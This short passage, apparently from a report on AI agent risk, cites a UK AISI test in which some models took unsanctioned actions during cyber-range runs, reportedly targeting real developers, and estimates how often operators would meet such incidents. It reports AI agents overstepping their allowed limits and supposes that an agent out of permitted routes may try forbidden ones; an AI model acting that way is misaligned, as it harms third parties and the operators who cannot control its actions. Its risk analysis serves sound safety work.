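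A run can also go badly for an operator even if it reaches its goal. UK AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges in July 2026 and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both with their providers' filters switched off. If that rate of about 8% applied independently to each run, an operator who made 20 runs would have an 82% chance of at least one such incident, though the risk clearly depends on the model. Persistence after a failure may add to the risk, since an agent that has run out of permitted routes may try a forbidden one.
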